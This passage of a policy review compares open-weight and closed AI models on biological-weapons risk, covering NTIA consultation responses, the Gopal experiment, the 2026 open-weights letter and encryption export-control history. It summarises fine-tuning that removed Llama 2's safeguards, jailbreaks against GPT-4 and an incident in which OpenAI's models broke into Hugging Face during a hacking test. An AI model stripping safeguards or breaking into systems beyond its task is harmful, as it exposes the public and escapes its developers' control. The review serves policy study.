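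The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general AI models that do very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do very well at them. The first such task the order listed was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

NTIA asked nine main questions, most of them in several parts. It asked whether states or other groups could use open weights to create new threats, including threats to public health, and how those threats compared with the ones from closed models and from "other types of software systems and information resources". This comparison was, in effect, a question about marginal risk. NTIA also asked how governments and companies could make plans that would remain useful as the technology changed. Respondents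 could use the January experiments to compare threats, but planning for later models required a forecast.

### Six respondents

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity organization, responded to the consultation. Two companies with a direct stake in open models, Meta and Hugging Face, each answered NTIA's questions one by one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote the longest discussion of biological weapons among the responses favoring openness. Castro (2024) responded for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of data and AI. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, published a response that 21 people signed in a personal capacity, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Stefano Maffulli,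 who then led the Open Source Initiative.

| Respondent | Evidence on biology | Present or future models | Compared with | Analogy | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | RAND and OpenAI experiments, cases of retrained open models | Future | Internet, older biology software | Export controls on weapons technology | Prepare narrow export controls but do not impose them yet |
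| Center for Democracy & Technology | RAND and OpenAI experiments, a 1997 Justice Department report | Mostly present | Internet, closed models, small specialized models | Open-source software, encryption | Monitor for a future risk threshold |
| Stanford HAI | The signatories' own review of the literature | Present | Search engines, Wikipedia, closed models | None developed | Require evidence before setting requirements, fund research |
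| Meta | Its own weapons tests of Llama 2 | Present risks, future parity with closed models | Existing technology, closed models | Encryption controls on early web browsers | Minimize restrictions, agree on common tests |
| Hugging Face | A passing reference to protein design | Present | Other software, closed models | Malware, open-source software | Start with voluntary reporting |
| Castro | None | Present | Search engines, closed models | Encryption, getaway cars | Do not restrict open models |

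Six of the 332 comments cannot show how common each position was. Finding out how the two communities divided would require classifying all 332, and because respondents chose themselves, even that would not reliably show how the wider public divided. Organizations also write such comments to persuade. A biosecurity center has a professional interest in the threat it studies, and Hugging Face would have lost business under restrictions. Meta told NTIA that open release was in its "corporate DNA", but also that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". Two years later, it launched Muse Spark through its own service.

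None of the six organizations estimated the probability that anyone would use an open model in a biological attack, so their comments cannot show whether the two communities expect different amounts of misuse. The comments are better evidence of which comparisons each organization thought fair and how much proof it wanted.

### Two accounts of the same experiments

Only two of the six responses discussed the RAND and OpenAI experiments. Meta and Hugging Face did not mention them, although the results would have helped their case. Meta relied on its own testing of Llama 2, an open model released in 2023. More than 350 people had probed the model for many kinds of harmful behavior, and Meta had specifically tested whether it could help someone produce weapons, including biological ones. Meta's response gave no results from those tests.

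The Center for Democracy & Technology presented the two experiments as confirmation of the Justice Department's 1997 conclusion that anyone who wanted to make a weapon of mass destruction could easily find detailed instructions. It wrote that both had found the information from chatbots "essentially similar" to what people could get from the internet, and that OpenAI had found mild gains on "only two of the five metrics".

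The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also reported no significant difference. But it drew attention to the experts in OpenAI's study who had used GPT-4, writing that their accuracy had improved on "all five metrics".

These two statements are compatible because each organization counted something different. The Center for Democracy & Technology counted OpenAI's measures, of which only accuracy and completeness had improved. The Johns Hopkins center counted OpenAI's five tasks, which it called metrics, and the experts with GPT-4 had been more accurate on all five. Both counts are correct, and each organization chose the one that suited its argument.

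Both sides also drew stronger conclusions than the experiments could support. Neither RAND nor OpenAI had shown that chatbots were no better than the internet. RAND's results were compatible with chatbots making plans somewhat worse or somewhat better, and OpenAI had called its own findings inconclusive. The Center for Democracy & Technology then wrote that it would be reasonable to assume similar results for chemical and nuclear weapons, although no public study had tested whether chatbots help with those. On the other side, the five-for-five count is weak evidence that future models might help, because the same fifty experts did all five tasks.

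Neither experiment compared an open model with a closed one, which was what NTIA needed to know.

### Accepting the results and planning for the next model

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security conceded most of the openness advocates' points about the evidence. It agreed that the chatbots available at the time did not substantially help people plan a biological attack. It noted that writing a competent plan is very different from having the skill and resources to carry it out, and cited Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel, whom sceptics of bioterrorism also cite. It also accepted marginal risk as the right test, crediting the idea to Kapoor and colleagues.

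*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* came out the day after NTIA published its questions. The biosecurity center cited it, as did four of the other five respondents, counting the Stanford response, which several of the paper's authors signed. So the biosecurity center and its opponents used the same framework as well as the same experiments.

Respondents disagreed about what to conclude from null results on 2023's models. The Johns Hopkins center called models' present ability a "poor proxy" for what they could do in the near and medium term, and gave three reasons why the null results were "cold comfort".

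Closed models were improving quickly at tasks relevant to weapons, and open models were following. Researchers had also tested only part of the danger. Nobody had measured how much a model purposely trained on virology papers would help an attacker, or what someone could do with a chatbot and a biological design tool together. The center also pointed out a gap in the evidence for its own side. It cited an MIT team that had spent $200 on computing to remove Llama 2's safeguards on virology, but noted that the team had not compared the altered model's help with that of the internet alone.

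The remaining reason was laboratory automation. Machines could do a growing share of lab work, some could be hired remotely, and chatbots had begun to direct them. If hands-on skill became less of an obstacle, information would matter more. The center concluded that the government should plan for a "reasonable probability" that open models would one day give meaningful help to people making biological weapons.

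Later evidence supports part of this forecast. Open models improved quickly, and by 2026 several outscored virologists on questions about laboratory problems. The claim that practical barriers were falling has held up less well. In a 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, almost all the novices failed to finish the central tasks, with or without a chatbot.

That trial also counts against the Center for Democracy & Technology's argument that the main barrier to an attack was "material and logistical, rather than informational". Hong's novices had a laboratory and supplies, so a lack of knowledge or skill was stopping them.

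Meta, an openness advocate, told NTIA that open models would "continue to match, and exceed" closed ones and warned that the weights of closed models could always leak or be stolen. It argued that, for these reasons, controls should not target the release of weights. The Johns Hopkins center cited Meta's plan to spend billions on leading models as a reason for the government to prepare. Both expected strong open models, but Meta considered their arrival unavoidable, while the center thought the government might still be able to affect it.

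### The risk from open models compared with what

Respondents who agree to measure marginal risk can still choose different baselines. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security compared open models with the internet and older biology software. The other five respondents also compared them with closed models, which usually makes the estimated marginal risk smaller because safeguards on closed models fail too.

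The Center for Democracy & Technology doubted that fragile safeguards were a real difference between open and closed models. Research showing how easily people could undo Llama 2's safeguards had found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could adapt through OpenAI's service. Other studies had got past GPT-4's defenses well over half the time. The organization accepted that no one could withdraw published weights or monitor their users. By contrast, it noted, the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs had been able to block the customer behind fake phone calls imitating President Biden.

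Hugging Face argued that an open model would be more dangerous than a closed one only if the misuse required modifications that the closed service did not permit, software could easily recognize malicious output, and the closed model's safeguards withstood basic attempts to evade them.

In March 2024, few closed models could have met the last condition. Their safeguards have since improved, so the test now favors openness less than it did. Malicious output is harder to recognize in biology than in Hugging Face's example, malware, because an attacker would ask many of the same questions as a vaccine researcher.

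The Johns Hopkins center and the Center for Democracy & Technology also drew different conclusions from Evo, a small, specialized DNA model that both cited. Evo has seven billion parameters, and the executive order's definition of a dual-use model required at least tens of billions. The Johns Hopkins center wanted policy to cover broad biological design tools as well as the largest chatbots, because tools like Evo were growing fast. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought limits on large general models would miss the danger, because small models could produce equally harmful results and would be much harder to contain.

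Respondents widely agreed that a model's size is a poor sign of danger. Meta and Castro objected to rules triggered by the amount of computing used in training, and Hugging Face warned against relying on any single number. Castro saw no evidence that models above a given amount of computing posed new risks. Meta warned that smaller models, after further training, could pose the same risks with far less computing. The Johns Hopkins center likewise did not use the order's size threshold to decide which models its advice covered.

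### How much proof each respondent wanted

Stanford HAI's signatories asked for the most explicit standard of evidence. They wanted any assessment of an open model to describe the threat, existing attacks and defenses, the evidence that the model adds risk, how well defenses could adapt, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They had applied this standard to published studies of seven kinds of harm: targeted email scams, hacking, disinformation, biological threats, voice cloning, sexual images made without consent, and sexual images of children. They found a complete analysis showing added risk from open models only for the last of these.

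Some advocates of open models accepted the case against openness where someone had made it. Their preliminary assessment found considerable added risk from sexual images made without consent, and Hugging Face ranked the same harm as the most serious and pressing. That harm already had victims and cases to study, while no such cases existed for biological weapons made with AI.

The gap in the biological evidence can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. The signatories wrote that existing studies did not provide "persuasive evidence" of added risk, which is different from evidence that the risk is small. They had assessed hacking and sexual images themselves, but not biology. Even so, they concluded that binding requirements on developers should rest on "substantial empirical evidence". For a harm that has never happened, only experiments or an attack could provide that evidence.

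The Center for Democracy & Technology drew part of its standard from constitutional law. US appeals courts had treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, and in a 2000 case about publishing encryption software, one court wrote that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". The government would face an even heavier burden in defending a rule that required developers to get a license before publishing weights, because courts are deeply suspicious of laws that stop publication in advance. On this view, the government would have to prove its case before restricting publication, however large the possible disaster.

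It is uncertain whether that law protects weights. The courts had stressed that programmers can read code, which nobody can do with weights. The organization acknowledged this but argued that weights might deserve more protection than code, since people use them to produce an enormous range of text and images. If a court agreed, it might still block the US government from restricting weights, even if the government accepted every argument from Johns Hopkins.

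Castro was the least worried about uncertainty. He argued that it would be inconsistent to treat a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb differently from a search engine that finds the same instructions. He saw a precedent in the 1930s, when bank robbers used getaway cars and the government responded with better policing instead of banning cars. The search engine comparison holds only while a chatbot does no more than find instructions. It is of little use for judging a model that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, the ability that has most worried biosecurity researchers since.

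### The advice was closer than the arguments

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that the government concentrate on AI that makes it much easier to bring back viruses that could start a pandemic but are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new ones. It did not ask for a ban on open weights, but it wanted NTIA to consider whether export controls might one day be justified for models with these abilities.

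The United States has sometimes used export controls to stop people from publishing files domestically that foreigners could download. The center thought the Commerce Department could conceivably use them to keep dangerous weights off the open internet, though it called earlier attempts to control software a "cautionary tale". It accepted that vaccine developers and cell biologists might need tools with dangerous uses, but thought this justified access for them, not for everyone. It told NTIA that it was not proposing controls on any model at that point, but that the government should have them ready.

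The center also asked NTIA to consider whether similar models would be available from places that the United States and its allies could not control. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that only one of the open models with more than 35 billion parameters on Hugging Face's main ranking, Llama 2, came from the United States. Several came from China, and others came from France and the United Arab Emirates. Meta and Castro used the same fact to argue that American limits would give other countries the lead. By late 2026, Chinese companies were publishing most of the leading open models, which made the case for a purely American control weaker than when the center proposed it.

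On the openness side, the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that it could not rule out a material added risk from open models, and that the government should start building ways to detect such a risk. Meta said that some models should not be open, and that it had withheld a voice-generating model because people might use it for impersonation. Hugging Face suggested that existing controls on information should apply in high-risk settings. Of the six, Castro came closest to opposing all restrictions on open models, though he too wanted research into cases where they make serious attacks much easier.

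Two days before the deadline, a coalition of civil-society groups and academics, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in defense of openness. The Johns Hopkins center quoted the letter in its own response. The center agreed that openness brings large benefits and that broad controls on general-purpose models would be a mistake, and it noted that the coalition had admitted openness can sometimes increase risk.

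The Johns Hopkins center and the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed less than their arguments suggest. Both wanted the government to watch for a dangerous model. The biosecurity center wanted officials to prepare in the meantime a legal power to stop such a model's release, while the civil liberties group wanted them to improve the evidence first and keep any later rule within the First Amendment. Neither said how strong the evidence would have to be before the government acted. None of the six respondents proposed a specific trigger, such as a score on a virology test, a laboratory trial with a given success rate, or an intercepted plot.

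### What NTIA decided

NTIA published its report at the end of July 2024. It used marginal risk as its test, as most of the six had urged, and recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It also rejected a permanent promise not to restrict them, because there was too little evidence to justify either course.

Instead, it proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Officials would support research and testing, including of closed models, which at the time usually gained new abilities first. They would set thresholds for each kind of risk and keep enough technical and legal staff to tell when a model had crossed one. If that happened, the government could restrict access to the weights or reduce the danger in some other way.

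Respondents on both sides could be satisfied with the report. Meta and Castro got no restrictions, the Johns Hopkins center got a government that was supposed to prepare for stronger models, and the Center for Democracy & Technology got the monitoring it had asked for. This was partly because the report left the thresholds for later, and respondents were most likely to disagree about those. Low thresholds would let the government restrict models based on test scores, as a biosecurity researcher worried about warning time might want, while high thresholds would make it wait for proof that people had been able to do something dangerous with a model, by which time anyone could have downloaded it.

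NTIA could only make recommendations. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned its report, leaving any further work on thresholds to a new administration with different priorities.

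## Position papers and public disputes: whom each side trusts to control access

The respondents to the 2024 consultation were continuing an argument that had turned bitter the previous autumn over a small experiment at MIT. The two communities first argued about the study's design, and soon about who had paid for it and who would gain power if governments acted on it.

### An experiment with the safeguards removed

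Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in a paper on whether publishing the weights of future chatbots would help many more people obtain pandemic viruses, asked 17 people to question two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One was the version Meta had published. Outside developers had trained the other to stop refusing requests, so it would answer almost anything, and the team had then trained it further on virology papers. The participants ranged from beginners to graduate students in biology, and none were virologists. They had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic, and could search the web for papers the chatbots mentioned.

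Gopal and colleagues told participants to pretend they were planning mass murder and to say so in their questions, and 11 of the 17 followed this rule strictly. The team set the rule because it wanted to know what releasing a future model with perfect safeguards would do, and no such model existed. Even Llama 2's weak safeguards nearly always caught someone who admitted to planning a massacre, so for these questions the published version could stand in for a perfectly guarded one.

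The published version refused almost every such request, while the altered version tried to answer nearly all of them. No participant gathered everything on the team's checklist of information needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the altered model the right question themselves, and it could answer each time. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, no matter how well the developers had safeguarded them.

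The study had no group that worked from the web alone, so it doesn't show that the altered model's answers gave anyone an advantage. A real attacker would also lie about their purpose, and one participant who did so got help from the published version.

Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that the information was already online. They replied that people ask chatbots about things they could look up because a chatbot explains them simply and in one place. They added that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible.

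### The charge of propaganda

In November 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that set two conditions for treating open models as a biological danger. A chatbot must supply information that people cannot easily get from search engines, textbooks or videos, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. Anyone can read about atomic physics, for example, because the main thing would-be bomb-makers lack is refined uranium.

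The essay mainly criticized a GovAI policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. 1a3orn followed up every source the paper cited on biology. The strongest were statements from Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see. The only experiment on biological misuse was the exercise in which students questioned chatbots for an hour, with no comparison group. Gopal's study, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked a comparison group.

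1a3orn also applied Gopal's reply about convenience to web search. If good web search had arrived only in 2020, the same argument could be made with "Google search" in place of chatbots, yet few people would want to outlaw search engines. This is a fair objection to an argument from convenience alone, though it has the same limit as Castro's comparison with search engines.

1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where several members of Gopal's team worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have paid for honest research and failed to notice the missing control groups, or might have wanted citations to support a ban it already favored. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie in between, but complained that none of these studies could have found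 open models to be safe.

That complaint about the design is stronger than the one about the funder. Seger and colleagues did not call for a ban on existing models. Commenters also pointed out that 1a3orn had cited a researcher for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon, and that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Oxford institute where that researcher was based.

One of Gopal's co-authors conceded online that a group using only a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered including one but decided against it. The co-author also conceded that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models. The co-author asked whether people who were sure that chatbots would not help with weapons would also bet that they would do almost nothing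 for drug research.

1a3orn replied that speeding up all laboratory work by 40%, including terrorists' work, would probably be good for the world. That holds if harms and benefits grow in proportion, but not if a single successful attack could undo decades of medical progress, so the two were again disagreeing about the worst case.

A SecureBio employee then raised a problem that better experiments would not solve. Biosecurity researchers often hold evidence that they think is too dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of what convinced them. The employee admitted that researchers could misread such evidence. A critic responded that an organization asking for laws based on secret information should be beyond reproach in its reasoning and funding, and should pay people who disagree with it to check the work. Gopal and colleagues had themselves blanked out the items on their checklist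 and offered extra chat logs only to readers they judged, case by case, to have a legitimate interest, so anyone who distrusted the team had to take its central result partly on its word.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the demand for a fair comparison into a six-step procedure. They adapted it from threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The Stanford signatories proposed the six steps to NTIA as the standard. Of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues scored, Gopal's was the one on biology.

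| Step | What an analysis should establish | Gopal's score | Grounds for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | Clear | Names untrained individuals who obtain a pandemic virus |
| Existing risk | How great the danger is without open models | Absent | No account of how such a person could attack without AI |
| Existing defenses | What already protects the public | Partial | Mentions scarce skills and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials |
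| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the internet and closed models | Absent | No comparison with the internet, and no test of how well closed models' safeguards hold |
| Ease of defense | Whether society could adapt to the new risk | Absent | Proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent | No analysis of how models would improve |

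The last score is the most debatable. Gopal and colleagues said they were extrapolating to future models, but they did not examine how far or how fast those models would improve. The score for marginal risk is hard to dispute because the co-author who replied to 1a3orn had already conceded the point.

Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. They also noted that their six-step procedure does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, or cover unforeseen dangers, so a developer could complete it and still not know whether to publish.

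Some of the paper's 25 authors also had an interest in the outcome, since they worked for Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which all gain when people build on open software and models. The team applied a demanding test to claims of harm but did not score claims of benefit in a comparable way, though it acknowledged that the economic benefits were largely undocumented.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a later review, came from a wider group that included Kapoor, Bommasani and the safeguards researcher Stephen Casper. It found the research on chatbots and biological design tools immature and often speculative, and concluded that the tools then available posed no immediate risk. Seger and colleagues would probably not have objected, since they too thought AI was arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. The two papers disagreed about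 what to do before it reached that point.

### Two ways to distrust a company

Kapoor and colleagues put the wider distribution of decision-making power first among the benefits of open models. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say and do, and more and more people get information through such models. Anyone who can download and change a model's weights can set different limits.

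Seger and colleagues share the worry. They describe the leading laboratories as unelected bodies that mainly serve their own and their shareholders' interests, and they quote Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, who objected to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But they doubt that publishing weights solves the problem, because few people outside the big laboratories can afford to train a leading model from scratch, and a company that publishes one can adopt the improvements others make and hire from the community that made them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open models are unlikely to reduce the concentration of power among chip and computing suppliers.

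Openness advocates want to weaken whoever controls access by giving everyone a copy of the model. Seger and colleagues want to keep access to the most capable models restricted and have others oversee whoever controls it. They suggest releasing a model in stages, and letting vetted researchers download the weights or use a special service that exposes more of the model's workings. Developers would have to check each applicant's identity, purpose and funding.

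They also warned that a company might abuse this, since it would tend to favor outside researchers who helped its business and could steer seemingly independent research by choosing what each researcher saw. So they proposed that a separate body, with members from several sectors, should decide who gets access and how much. Their example was Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted governments to enforce such rules through licensing, fines or liability because developers might not adopt them voluntarily.

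Gopal and colleagues preferred to rely on insurers. Under their proposal, anyone who released a model's weights, or let someone steal them, would be liable for any resulting catastrophe, whoever caused it, and would have to carry insurance. Nuclear plant owners are already liable for accidents regardless of fault. Premiums would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, so developers would want independent tests to lower them, and no official would have to decide which models were safe. A critic called the proposal a ban in effect, arguing that such a rule in 1995 would have ended open-source software because almost nobody would have paid to release it.

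Much of this disagreement is about how regulators behave over time. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, one sceptic wrote that temporary limits would be much less worrying if they loosened once tests found the models safe. The sceptic did not expect this, because regulators avoid risk and rules usually tighten. Biden's executive order, then a few days old, was one of the threats the sceptic had in mind.

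Trump's revocation of the order is awkward for both sides. The rules did not keep getting stricter as the sceptic had feared, but the public oversight that Seger and colleagues were counting on proved easy to undo.

The think tank CFG would let developers open an advanced model only once there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. Somebody must still judge that evidence, and CFG divides the work among developers and funders, bodies that test models and set standards, and public authorities that enforce the rules.

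### The letter of July 2026

Nearly three years later, much richer organizations took up the same argument. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, and reports spread that some US officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and 20 other companies and organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the longer list includes Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but Anthropic did not sign.

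The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it safe. Outsiders can break into or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways that only the company could detect. If most of the economy relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories say open models let many more people look for flaws and fix them. They want any protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

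Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips from China, stopping companies from copying rivals' models on an industrial scale by training on those models' answers, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

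Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen at least some competition. He disagreed that wide access necessarily favors defenders, citing biology as an example.

### Whether defenders gain from wide access

The letter's argument about defenders comes from computer security. If criminals use a strong model to look for holes in a company's software, the company needs an equally strong model to find them first. The signatories never mention biological weapons.

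Seger and colleagues had already examined why this reasoning works for software. Attackers would probably find many flaws without help, so publishing the code gives away little. A patch usually fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. They doubted that the reasoning applied to AI models, and tentatively concluded that publishing the strongest ones would help attackers more. Repairing a flawed model is slow and often incomplete, and nobody can make people install the better version.

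Amodei applied similar reasoning to disease. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. His example of the best case was Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for covid vaccines. A vaccine maker who downloads the same model as the attacker still has to run trials and build factories.

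Both sides' arguments have gaps. Amodei picked the slowest defense, vaccines. DNA suppliers that check their orders may stop an attacker long before anyone needs a vaccine, whichever side has the better model. He is also forecasting how fast attackers will move. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices using 2025 chatbots could finish the main laboratory steps, even for a harmless virus. But the signatories have no evidence that open weights help biological defenders more than attackers. Experiments on uplift have measured only what a would-be attacker might gain.

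The letter omits a middle course, in which the company would let defenders use a strong closed model and refuse everyone else. This is roughly what Seger and colleagues had in mind. An openness advocate would ask who decides which applicants are defenders. A university in a rich country would probably pass the check, but a small public health laboratory in a country where the company does no business might not even be able to apply.

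### Who stood to profit

Almost everyone in the July dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that can build on open models without paying a rival. The letter also defends distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which helps companies trying to catch up. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers can download something nearly as good. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes accusations that Anthropic was protecting its products from competition.

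The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's complaint about copying hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. It also noted that Anthropic sells to the American government and military, so its objection is to the wrong state having powerful AI, which the firm called a policy argument, not a safety argument. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments. It does not address his concern that terrorists might misuse models, since a pandemic they caused would harm people under any government.

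Statements people make against their own interest deserve more weight. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, although it would have helped Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models. But they gave up little by signing, and both benefit if Washington becomes less inclined to restrict AI. Meta also signed, three months after launching Muse Spark as a closed model.

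Commercial interest matters most in the case of mandatory testing. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so a legal duty would add little to its costs. The greater difference between companies comes when a model fails. A company with a closed model can add filters, limit the dangerous features to customers it has checked, and keep selling. A company that wants to publish weights can't rely on such measures, because users can remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might help, and Amodei pointed to new research on making open models safer, but otherwise the company would have to keep the model closed. The same test for everyone could therefore act as a ban on the strongest open models, depending on what the law required after a failure, which Amodei's three proposals don't specify.

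### How much trust explains

Trust in institutions explains part of the disagreement that forecasts of misuse cannot. Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues viewed the models of 2023 similarly and were similarly suspicious of the companies that made them. They disagreed about whether public bodies could supervise those companies well enough to justify keeping some weights private. Stanford HAI's announcement of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues attributed the disagreement to imprecise claims about what openness does. In the paper, Kapoor and colleagues also cite "fundamental philosophical disagreements", some of which they expect never to go away, especially where people's incentives are involved.

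Trust explains companies' behavior less well. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and signed the letter in 2026, while Meta moved in the opposite direction. Changes in their business explain these moves more simply than changes in whom they trusted.

Recent events give neither side much reason to trust gatekeepers. The chatbot companies in the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation blocked users who had asked about biological weapons but did not tell the authorities. Mishcon de Reya argues that the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test counts against keeping AI closed. The incident is evidence that a company can lose control of a model whose weights it never published. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights, since anyone could then have run the same models and no company could have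 shut them down.

China's lead in open models makes it even harder to choose a gatekeeper. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, which would require Beijing to take part. He thought this was possible for biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. Someone who doubts that China would cooperate would expect American companies to accept limits while the same abilities spread from elsewhere. On this question, trust in Anthropic or Washington matters less than whether a person expects the Chinese government to keep such an agreement.

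## The past technologies each side argues from

The United States has never restricted the open release of model weights, so both sides reason from older technologies. Openness advocates usually cite the abandoned American controls on encryption and the success of open-source software. Biosecurity researchers cite the disputes over whether journals should publish research on dangerous viruses. In each case, the history supports the side citing it less well than a short summary suggests.

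### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed it with weapons, and companies needed a license for each sale abroad. Officials feared that foreign governments would use it to keep American intelligence from reading their messages, and by the 1990s they were also warning about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. Diffie and Landau (2005), who opposed the controls, tell this history in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages and now protects online shopping.

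The export rules depended on key length, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. In 1992 the government agreed to fast approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could then crack in about a month. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. Companies could sell stronger products at home, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and few wanted to build two versions. The rules therefore also weakened the encryption that Americans used.

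In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than export rules allowed. Copies soon reached foreign users over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He maintained throughout that someone else had put the program online, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did nothing. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

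The distinction between paper and disk was already hard to defend. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk of the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program online. A judge ruled in 1996 that code is speech, comparing it to a player piano roll, which carries music even though only a machine reads it. An appeals court agreed, then withdrew its opinion so the case could be reheard. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules and the court declared the case moot.

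*Public Interest Comment* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024), the Abundance Institute's response to the US consultation, applies the piano-roll argument to model weights, which, like piano rolls, people cannot read.

### Why the controls ended

In 1996, a National Research Council panel recommended looser export controls on encryption. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and the panel found that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. A similar panel of cleared outsiders is one way to check the claims of biosecurity researchers who say their evidence is too dangerous to publish.

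The government gave way in stages. It moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, freed most 56-bit products in 1998, and in January 2000 stopped using key length as its main test. Anyone publishing open-source encryption code only had to notify officials. The government still reviewed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains.

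Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to sell it. Programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source programs exported from the United States without it. The Pentagon wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which the controls had made less secure.

Loosening the controls on encryption did not obviously lead to the feared disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, one senator called for new controls but dropped the idea within weeks, and there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures. The old controls did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many secure websites still accepted the weak encryption designed for export under those controls, and that an eavesdropper could trick a browser into using it.

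The history doesn't fully support Castro's claim to NTIA that limiting the lawful distribution of encryption had "no impact on bad actors getting access". Diffie and Landau, who also wanted the controls gone, judged that the controls had held back the widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years. The controls failed once many countries could supply encryption programs and anyone could copy them over the internet.

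The market for open weights in late 2026 resembles the encryption market of the late 1990s in that second respect, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. But Zimmermann wrote PGP alone, while training a leading model takes a large company. A few governments acting together could still reach nearly all the developers of leading models, which was never true of people able to write encryption software.

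Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what the agencies lost when strong encryption spread, or whether they would have stopped more attacks if the old rules had stayed in place. The gains are public, so openness advocates can point to them.

### Open-source software and the search for flaws

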